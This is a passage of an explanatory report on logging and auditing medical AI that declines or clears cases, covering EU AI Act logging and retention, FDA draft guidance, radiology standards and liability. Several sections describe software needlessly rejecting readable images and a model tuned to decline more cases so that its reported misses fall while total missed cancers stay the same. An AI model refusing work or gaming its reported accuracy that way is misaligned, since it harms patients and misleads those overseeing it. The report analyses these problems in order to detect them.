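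The US Food and Drug Administration's database of harmful events shows the same problem on a national scale. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues found 943 reports linked to AI devices between 2010 and 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of them, and the two with the most reports were a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor. These may be bad products, or their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting. Without knowing how often people used each device, nobody can calculate a failure rate. Two reports were classified as deaths, and each stated either that the device was not to blame or that nothing suggested it was.

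Some faults are visible only across many reports. Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns an 80% chance of disease to each of 100 patients, of whom 30 are ill. The prediction could have been reasonable for any one healthy patient, since one in five patients given that score should be healthy, but about 80 of the 100 should have been ill.

Needless refusals are even less likely to lead to a complaint. A patient who loses a day's wages because software rejected a readable photograph may never learn the reason. Nash and colleagues add that staff rarely report problems with medical devices, so a hospital that waits for reports will miss many errors.

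Complaints can still be part of a fair audit if the hospital also draws a random sample of cleared cases from the same period and scanners. Reviewers should read both sets together without knowing which patients later became ill, because a radiologist who knows where a tumour eventually appeared will find it much easier to see on the old image.

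## Legal duties and liability

An audit is possible only if someone has kept records. From August 2028, European law will require makers of most medical AI to build logging into their products, but it lets them decide most of what the logs contain. US law requires less. In both places, it is still unclear who is liable when a model wrongly clears a patient.

### What the EU requires of a log

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI medical device is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, this includes the vast majority of AI devices, including software for diagnostic imaging.

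Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The log must cover events that help identify risks or substantial changes to the system, support the manufacturer's monitoring after sale, and let the user monitor how the system operates.

Article 12 doesn't name any fields that medical devices must log. Its list of minimum contents (the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result) applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. A refusal or a change of threshold is surely relevant to monitoring, but a manufacturer could log only that each run was completed and argue that it had complied. Technical standards may eventually settle what must be logged. Their delay is one of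 the reasons the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives for changing the Act.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. Fimea, the Finnish medicines agency, says this calls for technical solutions that let people intervene in critical decisions. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which Article 14 requires two people to verify a result before anyone acts on it. The article therefore doesn't clearly forbid software that clears mammograms on its own, as Vara's newly certified product does. It is an open question whether someone who watches a site's statistics but never sees an image is overseeing the software effectively.

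### Six months and a slow disease

Article 19 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires manufacturers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Article 26 sets the same minimum for hospitals and other users.

A six-month minimum for keeping logs is very short for cancer screening. If interval cancers appeared at a steady rate over the two years between screenings, three quarters would appear after the first six months. In the invented record shown earlier, the woman's cancer was found 14 months after the software declined her mammogram. A hospital that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted the entry eight months before anyone had a reason to look for it.

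The requirement that the retention period suit the system's purpose may mean keeping logs for much longer than six months. A screening programme needs years to find out whether a woman it cleared was healthy, so a log deleted after six months can't support the monitoring that Article 12 is meant to support. That seems the better reading, but no court has considered it, because the duty does not yet apply to medical devices. Article 19 is also subject to other laws, particularly on data protection, which generally favour deleting personal data once it is no longer needed. A programme that keeps its logs for a full screening round plus follow-up should therefore record why it needs them for so long.

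Each party's duty to keep logs covers only the logs it controls. If the vendor's server stores the scores and the hospital's worklist stores how cases were routed, either party could delete its logs and leave the other with records that nobody can interpret. A contract can prevent this by setting the same retention period for both.

### Two sets of rules and a later date

These duties were to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending regulation, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028. Products on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly.

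How long that exemption lasts will depend on what counts as a significant change. A new model, such as the three that Vara introduced during the German study, might well end it, while a new threshold might not. Manufacturers could then delay the logging duty by keeping an old model. Cooley also gives a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may affect publicly run screening programmes.

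Until then, AI devices remain under the Medical Device Regulation, which requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents. The AI Act will add to these rules, although Fimea notes that a manufacturer can put the documentation for both into one technical file. Taylor Wessing reports that the European Parliament had proposed leaving AI devices mainly to the device rules, as the industry wanted, but the final compromise left this out.

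The logging duty could still shrink before it takes effect. The amending regulation allows the Commission to limit specific AI Act requirements where device law protects people equally well. A separate December 2025 proposal to revise the Medical Device Regulation would make the device rules primary and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. If lawmakers adopt it, the contents of a decision record may depend more on device law than on Article 12.

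The amending regulation also narrows the definition of a "safety component", which no longer includes AI that serves only efficiency, automation or convenience. This change doesn't exempt software that reads mammograms, because that software is a medical device in its own right. It might exempt a separate program that only moves cases between worklists, even if that program stores the thresholds that determine which women's mammograms a radiologist reads.

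### What US regulators ask for

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It was still a draft in October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finishing it was among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months. Even the final version will contain recommendations, not binding rules.

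The draft covers much of what a hospital would want to know before buying a model that can decline cases. FDA recommends that manufacturers explain how they chose any thresholds and whether they calibrated the output, describe the output's uncertainty, and report performance at each operating point. If customers can change the operating point, the instructions should explain how to tell which one is active.

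In an appendix on refusals, FDA describes two hypothetical phone apps that use the same model to detect a skin disease, but app A rejects more photographs as poor quality than app B. App A may look more accurate only because many of the photographs it rejected were good pictures of difficult cases. FDA therefore recommends reporting the share of rejected images and recalculating accuracy as if the model had got them all wrong. In the earlier example of 100 patients with a collapsed lung, sensitivity would fall from 94% to 80%. That figure is too low for a hospital where radiologists read the rejected images, but the calculation prevents a manufacturer from raising its model's reported accuracy by rejecting difficult cases as poor-quality images.

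The draft is weaker on monitoring after sale. FDA acknowledges that users may be less likely to notice a decline in performance when a process is highly automated. Yet it generally does not require a monitoring plan in a 510(k) submission, the route for devices similar to ones already on the market. It may require one for a new type of device, or make one a condition of approval for devices that need the fullest review. The draft recommends recording which software version produced each patient's result in validation studies, but it does not include a record of each case in its suggested contents for a monitoring plan.

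Version numbers matter even more because FDA can approve some changes in advance. Under the final guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe planned modifications in its original application and then make them without applying again. A hospital could therefore receive a changed model without any new FDA decision to alert it.

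Health-privacy law doesn't fill the gap. The security rule under HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. Like the DICOM audit entries described earlier, these records need not include the score or the threshold, so a hospital could comply fully and still be unable to tell which cases its model had declined. Federal mammography rules require clinics to keep images and reports for at least five years, but an investigator may still have no records from the software.

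### A professional standard

The most specific American advice on refusals comes from a professional body, the American College of Radiology. Its *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, encourages manufacturers to show whether the software is still processing an image, has analysed it or has rejected it, and to explain any rejection. It also encourages them to provide confidence scores where regulation allows.

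Radiology practices should keep an inventory of their AI models with version numbers, deployment dates, routing rules and criteria for which patients each model covers. They may also track how often radiologists override a model, to find people who need training or models that perform badly. Auditable logs should record the data that AI tools access.

The American College of Radiology advises against permanently storing AI outputs unless a physician has incorporated them into the usual reporting process. This makes sense for the patient's file, where an unreviewed result could mislead the next doctor. But a hospital that applied the advice to every log would lose the evidence about cases that no physician reviewed. Hospitals can follow the advice and still keep decision records by storing them separately from the patient's file.

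The document states that it does not set a legal standard of care and warns against using it in litigation, but courts may still consider it. The document cites an Iowa ruling that refused to treat one of the College's earlier standards as a national rule, but also an Arizona case in which a concurring opinion called such guidelines useful in determining what a doctor owed a patient. A practice that ignored the advice on routing rules could therefore have to explain why.

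### Who answers for a missed cancer

When a model declines a case and a radiologist then misses a cancer, the legal question is much the same as without AI, namely whether a competent radiologist would have found it. The American College of Radiology says that practices and their physicians "ultimately bear responsibility and liability" for the care they provide. If the model's referral never reaches anyone, a patient harmed as a result has a stronger complaint against the hospital than against the radiologist who eventually read the scan. In the Royal College of Radiologists' hypothetical case of the child's head CT, for example, nobody knew that the software had not assessed the scan.

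Liability is harder to establish when software clears a case alone, because no radiologist has misread anything. The patient could claim that the product was defective, or that the hospital chose, configured or monitored it badly, but a single miss proves neither. If the software misses cancers at about the rate its manufacturer disclosed, it is arguably working as intended, and a patient whose diagnosis was delayed may find that nobody was at fault. The patient's claim is stronger if the hospital used the wrong threshold or the software analysed images from a machine it did not support, but the patient would need the decision record to show either.

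The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, should make some of these claims easier. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply. The outer time limit for claims is 25 years when injuries are slow to appear. But if the manufacturer lawfully deleted its logs after six months, a patient who sues two years later may gain little from the right to see them.

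When a clinician overrules the model, responsibility falls most clearly on the clinician. The model's answer may also change how others judge the decision.

### How jurors judge an override

Bernstein and colleagues tested this in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). More than 1,300 US adults read about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. Each participant read one of five randomly assigned versions of the story, then judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

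| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34% | 56% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, but half its positive results are wrong | 49% | 73% |

The radiologist looked much worse after overruling a correct AI, and agreeing with a mistaken one offered little or no protection. Telling participants the AI's error rate helped the radiologist in the brain-bleed case. In the cancer case, the differences were smaller and could be due to chance.

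The participants each read a short summary alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive a judge's instructions and discuss the case together. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often radiologists would lose in court. Comparing the versions is more useful because only the information about AI differed between them.

None of the five versions involved an AI that declined to answer. Jurors might treat a refusal much like having no AI, since the radiologist received no advice to ignore. But a patient's lawyer could argue that the refusal was a warning that the case was difficult and needed extra care. That argument would be stronger if the screen had shown "uncertain score" than if it had shown "too many images", which is another reason to store the exact message.

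### Logs and hindsight

Radiologists have some reason to fear detailed records. In the German study, they did not accept 1,156 of the software's safety-net alerts. If any of the women whose scans triggered those alerts later proved to have had a visible cancer, the log would show that the radiologist saw a warning and rejected it. A jury would already know about the cancer when it considered that warning, whereas the radiologist saw it among many false ones.

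Fear of such a record could also lead radiologists to recall patients they would otherwise clear. In the Scottish study, reviewers recalled only 55 of the 1,345 women whom the software had flagged for a second look. If they had recalled every flagged woman to avoid being on record as overruling the software, they would have made 1,290 more recalls, or about 12 for every 100 women with an AI result.

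The same log can put a rejected warning in context by showing how often warnings lead to a diagnosis. More than 99% of the Scottish flags did not lead to a cancer diagnosis, though some of the women whose flags the reviewers dismissed may yet turn out to have cancer. The brain-bleed experiment suggests that jurors would judge an override less harshly if they knew that percentage. A hospital can't calculate the figure if it keeps only the records of cases that ended badly.

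It also helps if reviewers record their reason for dismissing a flag at the time. A code for "unchanged from earlier images", the Scottish reviewers' most common reason, takes seconds to enter and shows that the reviewer had a reason before anyone knew the outcome. The American College of Radiology suggests that physicians who depart substantially from its guidance consider recording why.

Without a log, radiologists could still be judged in hindsight. The mammogram stays in the archive, and an expert witness for the patient could run newer software on it years later. If that software marks a tumour, a jury may assume that the radiologist had the same help. Only a record from the day of the reading can show that the older version cleared the image or gave no answer.

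### Declining to avoid blame

If clinicians are liable for declined cases and manufacturers for cleared ones, manufacturers have an incentive to make their models decline more cases. Suppose an update to the earlier mammography model doubles the number of examinations it declines. The additional 3,000 examinations include 30 cancers. The model would have missed six of them, and the radiologists, who miss one cancer in five, also miss six.

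| In 10,000 examinations | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations declined | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Cancers the software misses | 12 | 6 |
| Cancers the radiologists miss | 6 | 12 |
| Cancers missed in total | 18 | 18 |

The manufacturer can truthfully report that its software now misses half as many cancers, but the women are no better off. The radiologists have twice as many examinations to read and are responsible for twice as many misses.

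To detect this, the hospital needs the share of cases declined under each version and threshold, along with the misses for the whole service, because a count of the software's own misses would not reveal it. The hospital also needs to know what the model would have answered on the declined cases, so the software must log its score even when it shows the radiologist nothing. Here, those scores would show that the model would have found as many of the 30 cancers as the radiologists did. When the software rejects an image before scoring it, the hospital can ask clinicians whether they could read the image, as in the Indian audit of Google's retinal software.

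A dated entry showing who changed the threshold and why would help distinguish blame-shifting from a sensible response to a safety problem. The hospital could also write a maximum refusal rate into the contract, but it should set limits on missed cancers too. Otherwise, the manufacturer could meet the refusal target by making the model answer cases it ought to decline.
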